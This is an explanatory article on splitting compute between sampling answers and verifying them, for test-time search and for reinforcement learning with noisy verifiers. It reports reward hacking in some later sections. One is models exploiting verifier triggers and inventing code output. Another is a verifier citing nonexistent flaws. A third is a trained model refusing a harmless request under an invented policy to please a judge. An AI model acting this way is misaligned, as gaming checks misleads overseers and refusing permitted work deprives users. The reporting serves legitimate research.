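Dughmi and colleagues also prove that when the pass rates are known, a pipeline gains nothing by storing candidates rejected without a check. A failed check leaves the threshold unchanged, so a candidate that isn't worth checking now won't become worth checking later.

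### Searching without knowing the pass rates

On a new problem, the developer doesn't know how a candidate's score relates to its chance of passing. The researchers' algorithm for this case, ADAP, uses scores only to rank candidates. It works in rounds with growing budgets. In each round it draws new candidates, adds them to a pool of unchecked ones, and checks the pool from the highest score down. It stops when a candidate passes. If the round runs out of checks before then, it starts the next one.

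When generating a candidate takes 1 unit of compute and a check takes 10, the first round draws 8 candidates and allows 6 checks. The second draws 32 more candidates and allows 12 checks, and the third draws 64 more and allows 24. Only hard problems reach the later rounds with large pools, because easy ones finish earlier.

ADAP's expected compute use is at most 154 times that of the best policy with known pass rates. This bound is too loose for planning a budget, but it holds for any problem the generator can solve, however difficult. The guarantee assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. Dughmi and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without one, the worst-case excess compute can grow in proportion to how much compute a check takes relative to a candidate.

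ADAP was tested on 60 problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and on medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems, with 512 stored solutions per problem from small Qwen2.5 models. The exact check compared answers with the answer key in mathematics and ran a hidden test suite in programming. Each check counted against the budget as much as ten candidates. Only problems with at least one correct solution were kept, which left 27 in mathematics and 83 in programming.

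| Policy | Cost, HMMT | Solved | Cost, LiveCodeBench | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAP | 1,819 | 100% | 748 | 100% |
| Best fixed split at about the same cost | 1,816 | 74% | 746 | 88% |
| Cheapest fixed split that solves everything | 5,330 | 100% | 4,102 | 100% |
| Ten splits, matched to known difficulty | 1,691 | 100% | 765 | 100% |
| Cheapest split for each trial, in hindsight | 602 | 100% | 180 | 100% |

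ADAP needed about as much compute as a method that used the correctness labels to sort the problems into ten difficulty classes and choose a split for each class. When that method could also choose new classes and splits for each random ordering of the candidates, it needed about half as much compute as ADAP on HMMT. When each check took from 1 to 30 units of compute, the most efficient fixed split needed 2.8 to 3.2 times as much compute as ADAP on HMMT and 3.6 to 7.2 times as much on LiveCodeBench.

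Some of this lead comes from stopping early. ADAP stops at the first pass, while the compute counted for a fixed split includes all its planned checks. A fixed split that also stopped at the first pass would use less compute than the table shows.

The assumption about scores held much better in programming than in mathematics. On average, a correct program outscored a wrong one 87% of the time, and the scores beat chance on 96% of the problems. In mathematics, those figures were 60% and 70%. ADAP still solved the problems where the scores didn't beat chance, because it keeps sampling and checking answers until one passes.

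ADAP's persistence is a problem on tasks the model can't solve. Dughmi and colleagues left out 33 of the 60 HMMT problems and 246 of the 329 programming problems because none of the 512 solutions to each was correct. Without a limit, ADAP might never stop on these. If a developer set a limit of 512 candidates and checked them all, each failure would use 512 + 5,120 = 5,632 units of compute. Failures would then account for 79% of the total compute in mathematics and 96% in programming. Over all the problems, the fixed split would use only 1.4 times as much compute as ADAP in mathematics and slightly less than ADAP in programming.

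### Adapting within a single solution

A solution can contain both routine steps and doubtful ones, so a pipeline can also vary the number of checks from step to step. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, Qu (2026) first discards proposed steps that break simple rules, for example by using an undefined symbol. A small learned model ranks the rest, and the verifier checks only the top few. The verifier checks more steps when the scores are more spread out, which Qu treats as a sign of uncertainty, but a wide spread can also mean that one step is clearly best.

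On MATH, the method was more accurate than best-of-n, majority voting and beam search, with 44% fewer verifier calls. Training the ranking model also required verifier calls to label every proposed step that passed the simple rules. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (2026) considers answers that must pass several separate checks. Its algorithm learns which answers take little compute to certify and divides one verification budget among their remaining checks.

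*UNISCALE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses both the model and the search settings for each query. It picks among six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, favours settings whose predicted reward is high or uncertain, and updates its predictions after each query. The reward depends partly on whether the final answer was correct, so a pipeline without an answer key would need another source of feedback.

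One part of that system, which needs no answer key, drops a partial solution if it can't beat the best finished one even with perfect scores on all its remaining steps. Suppose the best finished solution has an average step score of 0.9 and the limit is ten steps. A partial solution that averages 0.7 after four steps can reach at most (4 × 0.7 + 6 × 1)/10 = 0.88, so the system stops writing it.

### Planning from a small labelled sample

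A developer with many similar tasks can measure a few of them first. Iyengar built a planner that uses a labelled pilot, typically with 32 candidates per pilot task, to choose one split for the whole set of tasks. The labels show which candidates are correct and which the verifier accepted. The planner uses them to estimate how solve rates vary across tasks, how often different generators fail on the same tasks, and how the verifier's errors are distributed.

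It then uses the success formula to predict the result of every split the budget allows and picks the combination of generators, candidates and checks with the highest predicted success.

Iyengar measured regret on tasks outside the pilot. Regret is the number of percentage points by which a rule falls short of the best split in hindsight. The table averages regret over budgets from 4 to 256, where one unit is the compute needed to generate one candidate with an 8-billion-parameter model. CodeContests is a set of competitive programming problems.

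| Rule | MATH, simulated verifier | CodeContests, simulated verifier | CodeContests, real tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Planner, assuming independent errors | 1.69 | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| Rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues' exponents | 11.95 | 0.78 | not tested |
| Always use the strongest model | 12.35 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Divide the budget among all models | 16.73 | 3.62 | 2.33 |
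| Use the model with the best accuracy per unit of cost | 19.81 | 5.31 | 3.74 |

The two rules' 12-point losses on MATH exaggerate the planner's advantage. At the smallest budgets, both rules selected a 70-billion-parameter model that needed about 8 units of compute per candidate, so they could not generate any candidates and returned nothing. With a budget of 4 units, the planner drew three candidates from the small model and reached 36%. A developer would probably have switched to the small model too. On CodeContests with real tests, the planner's lead over always using the strongest model was not statistically significant.

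The better fixed rule also depends on prices. When Iyengar charged the same price per token for every model, always using the strongest model beat the planner by about half a point. The planner's regret never exceeded 0.62 points under the five ways of pricing real-test runs, but a rule that was best under one price could lose several points under another.

The planner's forecasts were much less accurate than its choices. On MATH, its largest forecast error averaged 11.1 points, while its regret was 0.54. If it overestimates every split by ten points, the best split still ranks first. A small pilot can therefore be enough to choose a split even when it can't predict the final success rate.

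A pilot also takes far less compute than estimating difficulty separately for every problem. Drawing 32 candidates on each of 70 CodeContests tasks takes 2,240 candidates per generator, only slightly more than Snell and colleagues drew for each problem. Spread over 10,000 later tasks, that adds about a quarter of a candidate per generator to each task, plus the labelling. But the pilot's tasks have to resemble the later ones, and its generators have to be the same. When Iyengar used small pilots of the oldest software agents to predict the success of newer ones, every forecasting method gave estimates that were far too low.

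### How strict should the verifier be?

The best acceptance threshold also depends on how many attempts the pipeline can make. Iyengar tested this on 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified, using a language model to estimate the probability that each patch was correct. With one attempt per issue, submitting every patch resolved 32.5% of issues, while submitting only patches with an estimated probability above 0.5 resolved 25.1%.

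If returning nothing counts as a failure, filtering a single attempt can't raise success, because it can only remove answers. Success falls from p to τp, where τ is the true acceptance rate. The two figures imply that this filter rejected about 23% of the correct patches. The filter may still be worth using if a wrong patch does more harm than no patch.

With more attempts, rejecting a correct answer matters less because another may follow. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time. A lenient threshold accepts 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and a strict threshold accepts 75% and 10%. The success formula then gives these results:

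| Attempts | No filter | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 28.5% | 22.5% |
| 2 | 30.0% | 40.9% | 38.4% |
| 4 | 30.0% | 48.6% | 57.4% |

The planner made similar choices on SWE-bench, using no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. Its regret was 0.33 points, compared with 2.62 for a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 3.58 for no filter. Its regret rose to 2.36 when it used average acceptance rates instead of modelling how the verifier's accuracy varied between issues.

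Returning the highest-scoring patch was simpler than using a threshold, and it did better than every threshold when there were two or more attempts. At 16 attempts, it was 4.4 points ahead of the best fixed threshold. Thresholds are therefore most useful for deciding whether to stop or whether to return a patch at all.

### Stopping early and sharing the savings

A pipeline that stops at the first accepted candidate can use the rest of that task's budget for unresolved tasks. Iyengar simulated this on CodeContests using the measured solve and acceptance rates.

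Stopping early with a separate budget for each task gave about the same success rate as the fixed plan and used 5% to 25% less compute. Pooling the saved compute, and updating the choice of task and generator after each rejection, raised the success rate by 0.56 percentage points on average. With an average budget of 16 per task, the rate rose from 7.14% to 7.82%. The result was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best fixed plan chosen in hindsight. Most of the gain came from stopping early and pooling. Switching generators helped only at small budgets.

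The gain is small partly because most of these tasks were not solved by any generator. Early stopping moves compute away from accepted tasks, but some of it then goes to tasks with almost no chance of success.

### Giving up on hopeless tasks

In the opening example, moving ten attempts to the harder problem helped because the model could solve it on 2% of attempts. If the solve rate were 0.01%, ten more attempts would raise the chance of solving it by only 0.1 percentage points, while the chance of solving the easy problem would fall by 1.6 points. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) examines when a shared budget should favour hard tasks and when it should abandon them.

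After k failures, one more attempt adds a correct answer only if the first k attempts fail and the next succeeds. Its value when the developer plans the budget is

p(1 − p)^k,

which is highest at p = 1/(k + 1). Both very easy and nearly impossible tasks gain little from another attempt. With r = −ln(1 − p), the best number of attempts is approximately

k* = max(0, ln(r/λ)/r),

where λ is the smallest gain that justifies another attempt, and depends on the total budget. At λ = 0.05, a task with a 3% solve rate gets no attempts, one with 10% gets about 7, one with 50% gets about 4 and one with 90% gets about 2. Harder tasks should get more attempts only until they become too hard for the budget.

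Bae reviewed 221 papers on dividing compute between inputs and found at least 13 that give the hardest inputs the most attempts. That minimum is approximate because language models helped classify the papers. Bae then tested such rules on stored samples, using the true solve rates and an average of 16 attempts per problem. The best rule gave each problem enough attempts for a 95% chance of success, up to a limit.

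On MATH problems, this rule achieved half of the possible gain over giving every problem the same number of attempts when the model was Llama-3-8B, which succeeded on 27% of attempts. For Gemma-2B, with a 9% solve rate, it achieved 13% of the possible gain. For two Pythia models with solve rates of 1% to 2%, it achieved none, although the best allocation would have gained about 8 percentage points. A rough way to predict whether the rule will help is to multiply the average number of attempts per problem by the average solve rate. The rule achieved at least half of the possible gain when this product was 4 or more, and at most 13% when it was 1.5 or less.

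When a checker can confirm success, the pipeline can choose its next task after each result. The simplest policy, round-robin, gives each unsolved task one attempt in turn. Without information to tell the tasks apart, no policy Bae tested beat round-robin by more than 0.3 points.

Using records of a related model's attempts at the same problems greatly increased the share solved. Bae combined these records with Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible solve rate for each unsolved problem and tries the problem with the highest draw. On MATH with Pythia-1.4B, the combination raised the share of problems solved from 14% to 27% at 16 attempts per problem. Two other policies that used the same records gained about as much.

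The records have to rank the problems by difficulty fairly well. In the controlled tests, the gain from Thompson sampling disappeared when the rank correlation between the estimated and true solve rates fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. Gemini and Claude rated difficulty from the problem text alone. Their ratings had correlations of 0.36 to 0.40 with the Pythia models' solve rates, and using them gained at most 1.7 points with those models. Drawing 16 samples from a smaller model to estimate difficulty lost 1.7 to 4.2 points once Bae counted the compute used for the samples. Methods that use records are therefore most useful for tasks that a developer runs repeatedly, such as a test set for successive versions of a model.

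Even with good records, Thompson sampling can do worse than round-robin on easy tasks. With newer Qwen2.5 models, it scored up to 4.2 points lower on a set where round-robin solved about 90% of the problems. The few unsolved problems needed more attempts, but Thompson sampling relied on imperfect records and directed attempts elsewhere. Mixing the estimates with the overall distribution of solve rates removed most of this loss, but also reduced the gain on harder sets.

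The checker must also very rarely accept wrong answers. On four hard sets, the gain was close to zero at a false acceptance rate of 5%. At that rate, a hopeless task has a 56% chance of leaving the pool within 16 attempts because the checker accepted a wrong answer. Round-robin then also stops attempting hopeless tasks, but only because it has accepted wrong answers to them.

Learned verifiers often fail this requirement on hard problems. Bae tested policies on GPQA questions that Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 30% of the time, with an average of two attempts per question. Round-robin solved 23% with a perfect checker, but no policy solved more than about 1% with the reward models tested. Those models rejected nearly all correct answers at thresholds strict enough to keep false acceptances low. A developer with a verifier like this should improve it before changing how the pipeline divides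 its attempts.

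## Does the answer change when the verdicts train a model?

A wrong verdict affects only one output when a pipeline uses it to select an answer, but verdicts used as training rewards change the model itself, with thousands of them acting together. Some errors average out over training, while the model learns lasting behavior from others, so the number of checks worth running depends partly on the kind of error the verifier makes.

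### From verdicts to updates

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. A common method for reasoning models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes n answers, and a verifier gives each one a reward, here 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. GRPO then computes the advantage of each answer,

A = (r − r̄)/s,

where r is the answer's reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the verifier accepts two of eight answers, those two get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

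Suppose a training run makes M updates, each with B prompts, n answers per prompt and k checks per answer. If a check takes c times as much compute as an answer, the total compute for sampling and checking, in units of one answer, is

C = MBn(1 + kc).

One update uses 32 prompts, with eight answers per prompt and three checks per answer. If an answer takes one unit of compute and a check takes a quarter of a unit, the update uses 448 units, of which 192 go to checks.

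### Why uniform errors only weaken the signal

Let r* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the verifier accepts every correct answer with probability τ and every wrong one with probability f, an answer's expected reward is

f + (τ − f)r*.

The first term is the same for all answers, so subtracting the group mean removes it and leaves the true reward multiplied by J = τ − f. The expected policy gradient, the average direction in which training moves the model, is therefore J times the gradient from a perfect verifier. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that this relation is exact only before GRPO divides by s, which adds another factor.

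More training samples can therefore make up for this kind of error. Suppose a model is right half the time and a verifier has τ = 0.7 and f = 0.3. If the verifier is used to select answers, precision can't exceed 70%, however many candidates the pipeline draws. In training, the same verifier still rewards correct answers more often than wrong ones, so with enough samples the model can become more than 70% accurate.

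### One check or three?

The gradient from a finite sample is the expected gradient plus noise. With N answers, the total signal grows in proportion to JN and the noise in proportion to √N, so reaching a given ratio of signal to noise takes a number of answers proportional to 1/J². Each answer and its checks use 1 + kc units, so the quantity to compare is

J² / (1 + kc).

If a verifier is right 70% of the time on both correct and wrong answers, one check gives J = 0.40. A majority vote of three independent checks is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), which gives J = 0.57. The table shows J² per unit of compute when about half the answers are correct.

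| Compute per check, relative to an answer | One check | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.128 | 0.184 |
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 0.053 | 0.046 |

Three checks are clearly better than one when a check takes a quarter as much compute as an answer. The two options are nearly equally good when a check and an answer take the same compute, and one check is better when a check takes twice as much. The break-even point depends on the verifier's accuracy. If each check is right 60% of the time, three are better until a check takes about 1.5 times as much compute as an answer. At 90% accuracy, three are better only when a check takes less than about a quarter as much compute as an answer.

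Assuming that half the answers are correct makes the variance of the reward the same for one check and for three. On hard prompts, where most answers are wrong, one noisy check accepts many wrong answers, so repeated checks are worth more. If one answer in ten is correct and the rest of the gradient is equally noisy for right and wrong answers, the break-even point for the 70% verifier rises from about 1.0 to 1.8.

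The compute for each answer should also include the training update. Training on a text takes about three times as many operations as writing it, so writing an answer and training on it takes about four times as many operations as writing alone. Three checks per answer therefore remain the better choice until each check also takes about four times as many operations as writing an answer. The break-even point moves less when measured in elapsed time, because the model trains on all the tokens of an answer in parallel but writes them one at a time.

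A majority vote also discards information, because it treats a 2–1 split like a unanimous verdict. The developer can instead use the share of positive verdicts as the reward. In the 70% example, J stays at 0.40, but the variance of the reward falls from 0.25 to 0.11. Each answer is then about 13% more useful than with a majority vote, and the break-even point rises from 1.0 to about 1.75.

Real checks are rarely independent, which favours making fewer of them. Suppose that on half the answers the second and third checks repeat the first verdict. The majority verdict then has J = 0.48 instead of 0.57. Even when a check takes a quarter of the compute of an answer, three checks are only 5% better than one.

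### The older problem of relabelling

Statisticians and computer scientists studied a similar choice long before language models. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) considered a developer who trains a classifier on labels from unreliable workers. A new example costs C_U to prepare and C_L to label, while relabeling an existing example costs only C_L. In reinforcement learning, C_U corresponds to the compute used to generate an answer and C_L to the compute used to check it.

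"Get Another Label?" simulated noisy labels on 12 datasets and trained decision trees on them. Repeated labelling sometimes beat labelling new examples even when labels were not particularly cheap, and could help considerably once preparing an example had a cost. Choosing which examples to relabel generally worked better than relabelling them all equally. When each label was 70% accurate, using three labels instead of one raised label quality by about 0.1. At 90% accuracy, going from three labels to 11 added little.

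Later work supports both sides of the trade-off. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added noise to the labels of handwritten digits and found that relabelling became more important as the noise increased. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) reports that when examples are cheap and labels expensive, it is better to label many examples once, provided the workers are accurate enough. Under the J² rule, single checks are also better when half the answers are correct and checks use nearly all the compute, because taking the majority of three independent checks nearly triples the compute but multiplies J² by at most 2.25.

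### Experiments with random errors

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of J by randomly flipping verdicts from unit tests. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight answers per problem and 1,410 updates per run. The table shows the average accuracy of five runs on 594 other problems. The model solved 12.8% of these before training.

| τ | f | J | Solved after training |
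|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Training helped when J was positive, did almost nothing when J was zero, and destroyed the model's ability when J was slightly negative. In their theory, the size of a positive J affects only how fast the model learns, so a verifier with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many updates as a perfect one. The runs were too short to show whether models trained with noisier verifiers would eventually catch up.

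The theory gives a factor of 1/J instead of 1/J² because it leaves out sampling noise. If a developer already uses so many answers per update that sampling noise hardly matters, the better comparison is J per unit of compute. By that measure, three checks are only as good as one when each check takes a quarter of the compute of an answer, and they are worse when each check takes more.

The two verifiers with J = 0.3 gave different results, probably because most answers were wrong at the start. At that point, the verifier that accepted 70% of wrong answers produced rewards with about five times the variance of those from the verifier that accepted none. Late in training, when most answers are correct, false rejections should add more noise than false acceptances, and the theory predicts faster learning with the verifier that never rejects a correct answer.

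Other models and settings tolerate random errors to very different degrees. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Ang Lv and colleagues that flipped the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4. Many training runs include a penalty for moving away from the original model. Rad and colleagues show that such a run settles where the penalty balances the reward. A lower J shifts that balance towards the original model, so longer training can't fully make up for it.

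Even random rewards can appear to work, although they have J = 0 and should produce no gain. In another experiment in the survey, they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is a quirk of the training method, the model's earlier exposure to the benchmark, or its general strength. A developer who tests a reward on only one model and one old benchmark could therefore credit the verifier with a gain that its verdicts did not cause.

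### When training reinforces the verifier's mistakes

The derivation of J fails if the verifier accepts some wrong answers more often than others. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of those. Another 10% are wrong but have a feature the verifier overrates, and it accepts 95% of them. It accepts only 5% of the remaining wrong answers. The average f is 0.18, so J is 0.72, which is higher than for any of the imperfect verifiers Rad and colleagues tested, but the overrated answers earn the highest reward on average.

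In a simple model of training, each unit of training multiplies the share of every type of answer by e^reward, then rescales the shares to sum to 1. Accuracy rises from 30% to 69% after about five units, then falls to 50% after 22 and 13% after 60. The average reward rises throughout, from 0.40 to 0.94. Taking the majority of three independent checks raises J to 0.82, but the verifier then accepts 99% of the overrated answers and 97% of the correct ones, so training still ends in the same place. Generating extra answers only gives a more precise estimate of an update in the wrong direction. Over-optimisation also affects best-of-n, but training teaches the model to produce overrated answers instead of occasionally drawing one.

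In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on decimal arithmetic, using both perfect and deliberately flawed verifiers. With a perfect verifier, accuracy reached 85.6%. When the verifier also accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the accepted word was "python" instead, accuracy fell to 0.6%. The models could start an answer with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic, but "python" led them to write code and then invent its output.

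To predict such outcomes, the researchers measured a trigger's conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the answers that contain it. Common triggers with a negative value tended to cause collapse, while those with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear during training. The verifier's overall error rate predicted outcomes poorly. In one test, the verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. Accepting only those on one side gave a lower initial error rate but worse results, probably because it pushed the model towards consistent over- or underestimates.

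Systematic false rejections did less harm. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both runs were slower than normal, but neither collapsed.

A model can learn to exploit only some systematic false acceptances. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines existing errors in a set of programming tests. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on other problems, and that false acceptances did not become more common over 800 updates. However, the survey describes two cases of collapse with a language model as judge. In one run, 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:", and in an experiment on MATH, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

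A developer can't reliably detect accepted wrong answers from the rewards, because they receive 1, just as correct answers do. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the information available during training is in general not enough to identify accepted errors, or to guarantee fewer of them without losing correct answers. They add audits that reveal whether some of the answers are correct, and use the results to correct the training updates. In their experiments, auditing only some of the answers reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

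Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect verifier on every tenth update largely fixed the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it on every second update. Even then, the trigger usually remained, because the model learned to combine it with correct reasoning. If a perfect check takes 20 times as much compute as an ordinary one, using it on every tenth update nearly triples the compute for checks, and using it on every second update multiplies it by 10.5. If the ordinary verifier has exploitable errors, adding some perfect checks may still be better than repeating the ordinary check.

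### Is a stronger judge worth the compute?

A more accurate verifier often improves the trained model less than the verifier's test scores suggest. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a trained verifier far more accurate than a standard program for comparing math answers, added only 0.8 percentage points when it replaced that program as the reward. TinyV, which runs a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier only on answers that a rule-based checker has rejected, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each update by 6%. A different combination of rules and a model added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. The experiments used different models and data, but the comparison suggests directing extra checks to answers that the existing verifier is likely to get wrong.

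*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that write out their reasoning with judges that score immediately, on tasks without a reference answer. GPT-OSS-120B served as the gold judge, whose scores counted as the truth. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, used the smaller judges to train other models, and had the gold judge evaluate the results. Agreement in the table is a standard statistic multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement.

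| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from rewards only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |

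Agreement on a fixed test did not predict which judges would train a model well. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored lower on that test than either 14-billion-parameter judge but gave better training results, as measured by the gold judge. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Longer reasoning also helped, as judges that wrote about 43 or 200 tokens of reasoning gave worse average training results than one that wrote about 980.

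Running the reasoning judges used as many graphics processors as training the model. But a small reasoning judge can use fewer operations than a large judge without reasoning. For a 1,000-token answer, the 4-billion-parameter judge uses about 1.6 × 10¹³ operations to read the answer and write 980 tokens of reasoning, while the 14-billion-parameter judge uses about 2.8 × 10¹³ just to read it. The small judge takes longer, though. Comparing answers in pairs instead of scoring them separately made training take roughly six times as long.

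After enough training, Llama-3.1-8B learned to get high scores from the gold judge by refusing a harmless request, inventing a policy that forbade it, and adding a note praising the refusal. The trick still worked after Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions to catch it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing benchmark. The extra compute had made the smaller judges better at reproducing the gold judge's verdicts, including its mistakes. Rising gold scores therefore don't show that the answers are good, and someone still has to read a sample of them.

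### More prompts or more answers per prompt?

A group teaches the model something only if its rewards differ. With a perfect verifier, the probability of this is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the solve rate. If the model solves each problem on 2% of attempts, a group of eight answers has a 15% chance of containing both correct and wrong ones, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance. With 64 answers to distribute, eight groups of eight therefore give an average of 1.2 useful groups, while a single group of 64 gives 0.73. The larger group provides a better comparison when it does contain a correct answer, but the smaller ones are useful more often for the same compute.

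A noisy verifier makes prompts the model can never solve more harmful to training. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, a group of eight answers to such a prompt has a 57% chance of receiving mixed rewards. The resulting update contains no information about correctness. It adds noise if the false acceptances are random and reinforces any pattern they follow.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, tested how best to spend a fixed total of generated answers by varying the number of prompts per update, answers per prompt and updates. In about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments, the best number of answers per prompt rose with the budget and then levelled off. For Qwen2.5-7B with 32 prompts per update, the best number reached 512 on easy problems, which the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time. It was smaller on hard problems, which the model solved at most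 6% of the time. The number of prompts per update had less effect within a moderate range, especially on easy problems.

Sampling larger groups of answers per prompt helped at large budgets partly because updates for one problem can make the model worse at another. At equal compute on easy problems, groups of 128 produced more even progress across problems than groups of eight. The best group size was smaller when there were fewer training problems. With 6,000 problems, performance kept improving up to 512 answers per prompt, but with 500 it peaked at 256, and 512 led to overfitting.

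Other results favour smaller groups. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares sampling five answers per prompt with sampling 64 on school-level math problems. Both reached similar peak performance, but sampling five used much less compute, while sampling 64 needed fewer training examples. A theoretical analysis, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), favours more prompts over more answers per prompt when every answer takes the same compute. If reading a new prompt takes extra compute, the best number of answers per prompt grows as the 2/3 power of the ratio of compute per prompt read to compute per answer written, so an eightfold increase in that ratio justifies four times as many answers.

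These results are compatible if a developer has enough fresh prompts for small budgets but has to reuse prompts at large ones. Cheng and colleagues similarly recommend more prompts when the training run won't repeat them. The developer can also vary the number of answers from prompt to prompt. *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) finds that this reduces the share of questions for which every answer is wrong.

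Cheng and colleagues counted answers but not checks. If a developer checks each answer three times, and each check takes as much compute as an answer, the same budget produces only a quarter as many answers. The developer should then look up the best group size for that smaller number.

### Using checks to label training data

Repeated checks can be more worthwhile when they produce labels for training a verifier, because the improved verifier can then be used for the rest of training. Shao and colleagues did this for DeepSeekMath-V2. They trained their first verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored, but it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing flaws that didn't exist. They therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Including its verdict in the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's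 analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier, without reducing scoring accuracy.

The pipeline then labelled new proofs as follows:

1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a flaw m times, and a majority vote decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
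4. If no analysis reports a valid flaw, the proof gets full marks. The pipeline discards any remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a real flaw, at least one of 16 independent analyses will find it 97% of the time. If every analysis reports a flaw and the meta-verifier checks each one eight times, labelling the proof takes 144 calls. That would be too many for every proof in a training run, but a verifier trained on the labels may learn to find the same kind of flaw with a single analysis.

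In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments but give no error rate. A flawed proof gets full marks if every analysis misses the flaw, so training on these labels could make the verifier more likely to miss such a flaw again. Having experts occasionally check proofs with full marks would help to find these cases.

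The proof generator also received a reward for judging its own work honestly. Its total reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for its self-assessment. A model that wrote a worthless proof but accurately explained the proof's flaws could earn 0.24, while one that claimed the same proof was perfect earned nothing.

Labels can also come from a judge's own repeated verdicts. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined a judge's current verdicts with its labels from earlier rounds and rewarded the judge for agreeing with the result. Qwen3-8B's average score on five benchmarks rose from 70.9 to 73.5, compared with 72.5 after reinforcement learning with human labels. But Gupta and Joshi report that rewards without outside checks eventually fail in long training runs. In one run that rewarded agreement with the majority answer, reward accuracy fell from about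 80% to 48% within 260 updates, while the average reward kept rising. In another experiment, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

### Training a model to check its own answers

A model can also be trained to verify. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models either to solve math problems or only to judge whether their own solutions were correct. In both cases, rewards were based on an answer key. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks after 1,000 updates.

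| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to check | Tokens per solution, trained to solve | Tokens per solution, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Training on checks alone made the models about as accurate, on average, as training on solutions, and their solutions were shorter. The 7-billion-parameter model used about a quarter as many tokens after training on checks, so a developer could sample nearly four of its solutions with the compute needed for one from the version trained on solutions. But accuracy differed widely on some tests, such as AIME 2025, where the same model scored 11.7% after training on checks and 18.1% after training on solutions.

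Training on solutions lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy as a verifier from 59.8% to 55.2%, while training on checks raised it to 65.7%. Verifier training also improved solutions in the ByteDance pipeline, which used a much larger model.

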